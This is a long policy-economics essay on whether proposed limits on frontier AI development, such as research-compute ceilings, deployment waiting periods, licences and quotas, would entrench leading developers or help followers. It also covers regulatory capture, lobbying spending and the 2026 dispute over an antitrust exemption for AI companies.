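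Meeting a standard often costs about the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose the tests, security and legal work for a licence cost $50 million a year, and firms would otherwise make a profit of 10 per cent on sales. The profit of a firm with $10 billion in sales would fall from $1 billion to $950 million, while a firm with $200 million in sales would go from a $20 million profit to a $30 million loss. Tradable permits don't have this effect, because a small firm can buy a small number of them.

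*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models that borrows from aircraft certification, shows how much work a licence could require. A developer would need authorisation before training a model. During training, it would agree on a list of requirements with the regulator and plan an experiment to check each one. It would then run the experiments, show that the model had passed, and follow safety and security conditions after release. The proposal lists the burden on developers among its five main challenges, and it would exempt models unless their training used a large amount of computing.

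That threshold would protect most small companies, but not those trying to reach the frontier. For them, the burden of the fixed cost depends on how much else they must spend. According to *Certified Safe*, the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, and would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A $50 million compliance bill would raise the 2024 cost by up to 50 per cent and the 2027 cost by 5 per cent. A company that can raise $1 billion for a training run can probably raise another $50 million.

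Waiting for approval could cost an entrant more than the tests do. If a young company spends $20 million a month on staff and chips, a six-month review costs it $120 million before it has anything to sell. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review. Reviews can also get longer. American drug regulators had 60 days to reject a new medicine under a 1938 law, and 180 days after Congress changed the law in 1962.

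Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing chatbots would harm competition and innovation, and that competition among sources of information can deal with some problems, such as misinformation, without licensing. Zhang makes a legal argument about chatbot output and doesn't measure how many companies a licence would keep out. The best measurements of compliance costs in a digital industry come from studies of a privacy law.

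### What happened after GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to meet many duties in handling it. The GDPR is useful here, although it sets no cap and requires no licence, because it suddenly imposed similar legal duties on large and small firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The measure of concentration was the sum of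 the suppliers' squared market shares, which rises when big suppliers gain share from small ones.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The rise in concentration may not have come from the suppliers' own compliance costs. Websites that were unsure about the law might have kept Google because a well-known supplier seemed legally safer. An AI licence could reduce that worry, since a small developer could show customers that it had official approval.

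The effect on mobile apps was larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they calculate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit to their privacy.

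The fall in new apps is the most direct evidence that compliance costs can deter entry, because it measures products that newcomers would otherwise have launched. But the law applied across the store at once, so it is hard to rule out other causes from the same months, including changes to Google's own rules. An unused hobby project also counts the same as a serious competitor in these figures. How much competition the law prevented depends on how many of the missing apps would have become popular, which nobody can observe directly.

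### Which barriers to expect in AI

For AI, these findings make a licence look like a more serious barrier than a free permit that firms can sell. Certificate-of-need laws and GDPR both seem to have reduced entry, though the exact figures are uncertain. Studies of free permits in Los Angeles and Europe found little effect on how existing firms behaved, but neither measured entry.

Hoarding has the least evidence outside laboratory experiments, but pollution markets may be a poor guide to how common it would be in AI. A power company rarely gains much by denying permits to a particular rival, because it has many rivals and they all sell the same electricity. A frontier developer has only a few close competitors and could lose a large part of its business to any one of them, so it would have more to gain from buying permits that a rival needed. A small permit market would make that easier.

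## Would limits on frontier AI protect the leaders or let others catch up?

A limit on frontier AI might freeze the ranking of developers, because a follower has to grow faster than the leader to catch up and the limit would prevent that. It might instead hold back only the leaders, letting everyone else close the gap.

In a post on X, Amodei says his preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models and leave alone companies that are catching up. He predicts this would hurt the leading developers' business and help challengers, including makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, predicts that limits would protect the leaders, arguing that only rich companies could afford mandatory testing and that restrictions on open models would harm smaller firms.

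Amodei's own essays don't always fit his prediction that limits would cost the leaders their advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether a limit erodes or preserves the leaders' advantage depends on the rule, and the 2026 proposals differ a lot.

### A ceiling on research compute

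Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 per cent ceiling on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

An equal percentage ceiling doesn't change the ratio between two companies that used to spend the same share on research. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 20. If both spend 64 per cent on research, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, they have 64 and 12.8 units for it, a ratio of 5 to 1. Under the ceiling they have 15 and 3, which is still 5 to 1. In general, if L and F are the two companies' total compute and s is the permitted share, the ratio is

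sL / sF = L / F

If two companies can each afford 10 units for research, an absolute ceiling of 10 units on both removes the larger company's advantage in how much it can use.

Five times the compute makes research less than five times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. The last column of the table uses that square-root rule.

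| Rule | Leader's research compute | Follower's research compute | Compute ratio | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit, both spend 64% | 64 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| No limit, follower spends 90% | 64 | 18 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 15% ceiling for both | 15 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 15% ceiling for the leader only, follower spends 90% | 15 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Absolute ceiling of 10 for both | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

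A young company with few customers may well spend 90 per cent of its compute on research. The equal percentage ceiling puts that company further behind. The leader's advantage in research compute grows from 3.6 times to 5 times, because the follower can no longer partly make up for its smaller size by devoting a larger share of its compute to research.

A percentage ceiling also makes customers more valuable to a developer. Each extra hour of capabilities research requires 5.7 more hours of something else, such as serving customers or safety research. If the research hour is worth $17 more than it costs, the company could lose up to $3 on each of those other hours without losing money overall. A leader might therefore sell its service below cost so that it can do more research. Customers would pay less, but a follower would find it harder to win the customers it needs for its own research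 allowance.

Makers of open-weight models face a version of this problem because other companies run their models. A developer could have millions of users but serve hardly any of them on its own computers. Unless the rule gave it credit for users served by other companies, the developer would have a small research allowance however popular its models were.

Equal ceilings can lengthen a lead in time without changing the ratio of research speeds. Under the square-root rule, cutting the leader's research compute from 64 units to 15 roughly halves its speed, and a follower that also used 64 per cent of its compute for research would slow by the same proportion. If the follower was six months behind and relied on its own research, it would now need about a year to reach the leader's current position.

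But followers also copy, for example through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If a follower can reproduce any new model within six months, its lag stays at six months, and the leader gets only half as far ahead in that time. The same ceiling can therefore widen the leader's advantage over a follower that does original research and narrow it over one that imitates.

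### A minimum for customers

The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues pursues the same goal by setting minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In their example, a company must devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it does in the open. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, which is 5 units for the leader and 1 for the follower, so the ratio between them is again unchanged.

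The 70 per cent minimum is much harder on companies without customers than the 15 per cent ceiling is. Under Larsen and Dean's ceiling, a start-up could at least do safety research with the rest of its chips, but under the August example it would have to find customers, leave chips idle or get rid of them. A leader that now uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, would have to use almost four times as much. During a shortage of computing, it could probably do that by cutting prices.

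The open safety research, by contrast, would help followers. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from that quarter of its compute, with few exceptions. In the example, the leader would publish research done with 25 units of compute, more than the follower's entire stock of 20. Lifland and colleagues want publication partly because it discourages companies from using the safety share to improve their models, so followers would learn more about safety than about building better models. That could still save them a lot of work if they later had to pass a safety test.

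Lifland and colleagues also offer a simpler short-term option, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Companies could then be required to use all their compute to serve customers. The company with the best model when the ban began would keep its lead until the ban ended, unless an exempt or foreign company overtook it. The Institute for Progress's plan would leave competition as it is until automated AI research passed a risk threshold, and only then move compute and staff towards applications.

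### Waiting periods

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Every frontier company would give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would cost a large company little. The common limits matter more for competition, but the essay describes them only broadly, and companies that agreed on them among themselves might need an antitrust exemption.

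His November essay proposes requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable frontier model before using that model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Two analyses use AI Futures Project models to estimate the delay from a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.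 These figures are medians from very uncertain models.

A delay of a few months might not give safety research enough time, but it is long compared with the leads in this industry. Parrack puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months, and Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. If only the leaders had to wait, followers who kept their old pace could close most of that gap.

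The effect on an exempt follower depends on the length of the wait. If the follower is three months behind, its newest model is as good as the one the leader finished three months ago. With a 90-day wait, the two companies do research with equally good models. With the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, the follower does research with a model six months ahead of the one the leader can use.

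If the follower has to wait as well, the leader keeps its advantage, except that a waiting period would shrink the head start developers now get from using a new model internally before anyone else has access. If the leader could not use its model for research until 60 days after training and began selling it that day, a follower could buy the same help at the same time. The leader's terms of service would have to allow this, and the follower would have to be able to afford enough of it.

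elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, as two AI Futures Project researchers call themselves on the forum LessWrong, separate a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, a company does research with models that are some months old. Under a freeze, nobody may do research with a model above a set level of capability. A freeze is kinder to followers. Once they reach the set level, they have research assistants as good as the leader's, and only its larger stock of compute and better staff still set it apart. With a lag, the leader's permitted model goes on improving and stays ahead of theirs.

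Either rule would be hard for open-weight developers to follow, because once a company has published a model, it can't stop others from using it for research. To make the wait effective, a government would have to delay the publication of open models near the frontier, though it could exempt weaker ones.

### Safety gates and licences

The idea of licensing frontier AI is older than the pacing debate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier developers, and discussed requiring a licence to develop or release a frontier model. Amodei's latest position comes close to this. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he suggested two methods in September, limiting research compute and blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, and now prefers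 the second. Because the government could also stop a training run, Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train.

If companies must have safeguards in place before they go beyond a given level of capability, the leader has to stop first. Followers below that level can continue while the leader works on its safeguards, so the gap narrows. If the leader then publishes its safety methods, the followers can use them and meet the requirement soon afterwards. If it keeps the methods secret, or they need thousands of hours of specialist work, the leader pulls ahead again while the others are held at the limit.

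Requiring safety approval for frontier models would slow the leaders only if the approval process works. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements, and pressure to approve models might lead them to let companies carry on much as before. The leaders would then lose little time. A small firm might lose more, because complicated safety arguments take staff to write.

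The gate wouldn't affect companies with little compute as long as their models stayed well below it. An open-weight developer whose model reached the gate would find it harder to show that the model was safe than a company that runs its model on its own servers, because users who download a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. The gate might therefore delay a closed model but permanently block an open one.

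OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise as developers proved their safeguards. Followers could catch up with leaders who had reached the limit, but Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce it. Leicht describes a related rule, a speed limit that allows only so much progress at a time. If every company had to keep to the same speed, the gaps between them would stay the same. The gaps would close only if the limit applied just to the leading company.

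### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A limit's effect on competition depends partly on what would happen without it. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes. If AI is a natural monopoly, a limit that slows the biggest developer might keep rivals in business. If it isn't, a limit that keeps out newcomers could create market concentration that wouldn't otherwise have arisen.

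Some scholars argue that AI is a natural monopoly. Training a model costs the same however many customers it serves, so the largest company has the lowest cost per customer. It can offer its model cheaply or free, gather data from its many users and train a better model, which attracts more users. These scholars want governments to act early, for example by regulating prices or funding a public competitor. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly.

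The number of developers a market can support depends on its size as well as on fixed costs. Suppose customers spend $70 billion a year on AI. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion a year, seven developers would together spend only a tenth of that revenue on training. If it costs $20 billion a year, the revenue would cover training for at most three developers, before any of their other costs.

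So far, several companies have been able to compete at the frontier. Third Way, a Washington think tank, listed frontier models from seven developers in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Mistral, which is French, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, both publish model weights. But the number of companies doesn't show their market shares, and some of the seven may be spending money from investors or their other businesses in the hope of outlasting most of their rivals.

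Switching between models also seems fairly easy, at least for large buyers. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the company's harness, the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a task. The harness can rotate between Microsoft's own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight ones. Thompson had argued in the spring that agents work best when one company builds both the model and the harness, which would have let Anthropic and OpenAI keep more of the profit. He has since become less sure, partly because he built a harness himself, though he found it very difficult.

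Amodei holds roughly the opposite view from Goldstein and Salib. In his X post, he says that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, mainly because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute and data. He thinks open weights don't solve this because an open model still benefits whoever has the most chips to run it on.

The seven developers are better evidence about the past than about a period in which AI does much of the research. The company with the best model could then build the next one faster, so a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. This effect makes the old argument about user data look minor. Limits could also help followers most in such a period, because waiting periods and research ceilings both reduce how much a company can use one model to speed up work on the next. Larsen and Dean's ceiling would also slow the improvement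 a company gets from user data, since they count customer traffic that it trains on as part of its capabilities share.

### Exemptions and moving thresholds

Amodei's prediction relies on exempting the companies that are catching up, as some laws already do. He points out that SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) explains that thresholds like these let regulators focus on the most advanced developers and spare smaller ones.

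How the threshold changes over time matters as much as where it starts. If it is a fixed level of revenue, a successful follower will eventually cross it and face the same rules as the leader, perhaps while still well behind. If the rule instead covers only models within, say, three months of the best one, followers can narrow the gap to three months but then have to slow down. Customers would have more good models to choose from, but the followers would never threaten the leader's position.

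A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell fourfold a year (an invented rate), after two years a company just below the threshold could train a model that would once have taken 16 times the threshold. Companies could reach today's frontier while staying exempt. This would help followers, but the limit would stop restricting the capabilities it was meant to restrict unless the government lowered the threshold, and each reduction would bring smaller firms under the rules.

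Companies can also improve models without a larger initial training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined an assumption behind nearly every major AI rule, that progress comes mainly from pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous body of data. A limit on pretraining alone would leave later stages open to everyone, and the leaders have more compute for those too.

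Small companies don't always need much compute to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 250,000 times less than the EU threshold. FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step in transformers, took about 6 × 10²⁰, or 16,000 times less. ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed a lot of hardware at once, roughly what a few dozen H100s provide today. These are past successes, and a company still needs far more compute to train a leading model with its discovery. But they suggest that a ceiling on research compute wouldn't stop a small firm from making similar discoveries.

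In the fourfold example, a follower gets the improvement only if it makes the discovery itself or learns of it, for example from a published paper. If leaders kept their best methods secret, they could keep improving under a compute ceiling while followers with the same ceiling did not improve.

Exemptions can also help the leaders indirectly. A capped company could pay an exempt start-up to do research that the company is no longer allowed to do itself. The start-up's owners would gain, but the leader would get the results. Larsen and Dean count the use of outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most.

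### Foreign companies

American rules don't bind developers in China, so a ceiling on the share of compute used for research could let them catch up. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Suppose both now use 64 per cent of their compute for research. If only the American company has to obey a 15 per cent ceiling, its research compute falls from 3.5 times the Chinese company's to 0.8 times, and its research becomes about 9 per cent slower than its rival's. A ceiling of about 18 per cent would leave the two with equal research compute. A ceiling of about 37 per cent would leave the American company with twice as much as the Chinese company, which Parrack thinks would let America's lead grow.

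So the choice between 15 and 37 per cent could decide whether the foreign follower catches up, if it relies on its own research. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies rely partly on American work, so American pacing would slow them too by leaving them weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack warns that the American lead is worth little while rivals can steal it, and wants developers to use the extra time to improve their security. The square-root rule leaves out copying, so the 9 per cent figure probably overstates how well an independent Chinese company would do.

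If chip controls kept Chinese developers short of chips, American companies could accept a lower ceiling without falling behind. Anthropic describes compute as the democracies' main advantage and opposes anything that would help China catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three chip-control bills in November.

Foreign competition would also hold down what the American leaders could charge, even if American rules kept out every domestic challenger. American open-weight developers might do worst, because they could face the same limits as the leaders while competing with free foreign models that weren't subject to them.

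## Why would leading companies ask for limits, and how could they shape them?

In 2026, several leading AI companies supported limits on their own industry, although limits would slow their research and could delay their products. Their executives say they fear what AI could do if nobody controls it. Economists have also known for decades that a limit can raise the profits of the companies it restricts, so a company could want one even if it didn't share that fear.

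### How a quota can replace a cartel

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments usually set limits on pollution when economists recommended taxing it. They argued that polluting firms preferred limits and had more influence over the decision than anyone else. A tax takes money from every firm, while a quota makes them all cut production together, as a cartel would. This raises the price, and the firms keep the extra money as long as newcomers can't enter.

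Buchanan and Tullock studied an industry of many small firms, but the argument also works for a few large ones. Suppose four equal companies sell an AI service that costs $40 a unit to supply. If they sell Q million units in total, the price in dollars is

P = 100 − Q

With no limit, each company sells the amount that earns it the most, given what the others sell. If the others sell X million units in total, its best choice is (60 − X)/2 million. With four equal companies, each sells 12 million units at $52 and earns $144 million.

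Now the government caps total sales at 40 million units. The table compares three ways of doing this.

| | Units sold (millions) | Price | Profit of each company ($ millions) | Government revenue ($ millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 48 | $52 | 144 | 0 |
| Free quota of 10 million each | 40 | $60 | 200 | 0 |
| Tax of $10 a unit | 40 | $60 | 100 | 400 |
| Fully competitive auction of 40 million permits | 40 | $60 | 0 | 800 |

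In the chip-hour market, where many companies competed, a tax and an auction raised the same amount. Here the amounts differ because the four companies already hold back output to keep the price up. A $10 tax is enough to reduce sales to 40 million, but the price is then $20 above cost, and the companies keep the other $10. In an auction that outsiders with the same costs can join, bidders push the permit price up to $20, because that is how much a winner can make with each permit. If only the four companies could bid, the permit price might stop at $10, the same as the tax, because each would take into account that selling more lowers the price of everything it sells.

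The free quota raises the companies' combined profit by $224 million and costs their customers $352 million. The companies profit more under any free quota between 12 and 48 million units than they would with no limit, so the government could cut sales by almost three-quarters before they had a financial reason to object.

The companies would find it hard to arrange this themselves. If each of the four promised to sell 10 million units, one that secretly sold 15 million would earn $225 million instead of $200 million. Such a promise would also break American antitrust law. A government quota is legal, and officials punish any company that exceeds it.

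Companies under a limit gain less if a rival is exempt. Suppose five equal companies would each earn $100 million with no limit. The government restricts four of them to 8 million units each and leaves the fifth alone. The fifth expands from 10 to 14 million units and earns $196 million, while the other four earn $112 million each. With a stricter limit of 4 million units each, the four would earn only $88 million each, less than with no limit. Leaders who wanted a limit to raise their profits would therefore want it to cover their followers too. Amodei's stated preference for slowing only the very best models doesn't fit that motive well.

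Most of the 2026 proposals limit research instead of sales, so the example fits them only loosely. A research limit could still raise profits by stopping an expensive race. If four companies each spend $10 billion a year on research mainly to keep up with one another, and all cut that to $6 billion, each could keep the same customers and save $4 billion a year. Customers would wait longer for better models. But the companies could lose money if customers would have paid a lot more for those models, or if foreign rivals didn't cut back.

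### What companies would spend to win a rent

Tullock modelled rent-seeking in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) as a lottery in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money that the rivals spend. A company that spends x, while its rivals together spend y, can expect to gain

R × x/(x + y) − x

where R is the value of the prize. If there are n equal rivals, each does best by spending R(n − 1)/n², so together they spend R(n − 1)/n. Two rivals spend half the value of the prize and four spend 75 per cent. With a very large number, the spending approaches the whole prize, as in Krueger's extreme case.

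If four companies lobbied for the $20 billion of permits in the chip-hour market, each would spend $3.75 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning. Together they would spend $15 billion, and each would gain only $1.25 billion on average.

Actual political spending is usually far below this. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) notes that campaign donations are tiny compared with the public money at stake. One explanation is that an extra dollar buys less influence than Tullock's lottery assumes. Companies can also waste money in ways that don't show up as lobbying, such as running extra chips to qualify for more permits.

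### Capture by influence, information and friendship

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. In return, it can ask for subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes or, most relevant here, control over who may enter the market.

An industry tends to win fights over regulation because its gains are concentrated. A rent of $20 billion a year, shared equally by four companies, is worth $5 billion a year to each. If about 340 million Americans paid for it equally, each would pay roughly $59 a year, and hardly anyone would study a licensing bill to save that much.

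The conservative columnist Erick Erickson gives the airlines as an example in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled who could fly the main American routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major airline. But Congress deregulated air travel in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, which Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain. Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of the theory fits somewhat better, because in it politicians also want customers' votes, so they give the industry only part of what it asks for.

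Companies can capture a regulator without donations or favours. The regulator may have to rely on them for facts, particularly in a field where most of the important research is secret. Its staff may hope to work for the companies later. Officials can also come to share the outlook of the people they deal with, especially those they admire, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture.

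Critics of Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators raise all three problems. The evaluators would come from outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to Anthropic, while those who earned as much would depend on people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

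Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it. But Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing the evaluators, though it wouldn't settle who pays them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually were. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.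 Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

### What would prove capture?

In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They think an accuser should first say what the public interest requires, in enough detail that others can dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also give evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

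Showing that a rule helps large firms is therefore not enough to conclude that they used their influence to get it, though this inference is common. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors.

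AI experts seem to worry most about that corrosive kind. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems the government takes up). Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 the influence of companies on academic research, and 9 control over the information that policymakers receive. Influence through status and influence through the media each came up in 7. These are opinions about how companies exert influence, and the study didn't measure how much that influence changed policy.

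### Money and lobbying

Companies have sometimes asked for regulation in public while lobbying for less of it in private. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The next month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the AI Act, including a provision that might have treated general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. These positions can be consistent, since a licence for future models is different from rules for existing ones, but a company can also support a licence that doesn't exist yet without having to comply with it.

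Campaign spending has grown since then. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI regulation. The $100 million is 0.5 per cent of one year's rent in the chip-hour market, so even a small chance of changing the rules would make such spending worthwhile for a company.

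Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that more than $3 million from Public First Action went to the campaign of Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. When opponents criticised the money, Wiener replied that the group backed him because he had been the first American lawmaker to pass AI regulation. The timing partly supports him, since he wrote SB 1047 in 2024, before Public First Action existed. Anthropic's money can't have given him his views on AI regulation, though it may have helped to elect him.

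Amodei has described some of Anthropic's private lobbying in a long post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says Anthropic judged in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it. He personally wrote several alternative versions and most of a letter proposing amendments. The company then tried to persuade other companies to drop their opposition, but they still thought the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic finally sent a letter of cautious support and Amodei called the governor, but the governor vetoed the bill.

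Critics could read the same events as a company weakening a bill before supporting it. Amodei replies that the original never had a chance of becoming law. Nobody can check that, because California never voted on the original with Anthropic fully behind it. But the letter does show how agenda-setting works in practice, with a company that knows the technology and offers finished text able to influence a law well before legislators vote on it.

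### The request for antitrust relief

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did harm. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms.

AI companies therefore need to be careful about slowing down together. In his September essay calling for pacing, Amodei said the government should help companies discuss doing so. He wrote that it wouldn't have to take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman supported a federal framework but said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Elon Musk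 of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of those subscriptions. They object to competitors replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the case rests on the companies' public statements. That could be a weakness, because the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and four executives praising an essay may not amount to one.

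Politicians were hostile as well. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as a ruse.

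These critics and Amodei may not be talking about the same exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Companies could use the waiver to compare ways of testing a model, whereas the broad exemption would let them agree on how fast each improves its models, which is much closer to the four-company quota. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that senators from both parties, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had proposed an exemption in July for companies that share information about threats. As described, it wouldn't cover an agreement about speed.

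Most antitrust specialists who have commented see little need for a broad exemption. Several months before the dispute, *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission* (Abbott, 2026) urged the antitrust agencies to promise not to challenge joint safety testing, technical standards and research. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would not extend that promise to bare agreements on prices or output, or to unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request implies.

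In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most of the published answers rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a plan is likely to be challenged. The answers are anonymous and a business lobby chose the experts, so they aren't a survey of the profession. One contributor warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, because of a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this defence.

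Regulators have also fined companies for agreeing to slow technical progress. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the carmakers had no safety reason for holding back, but the case shows that a cartel can limit a product's quality as well as fix its price.

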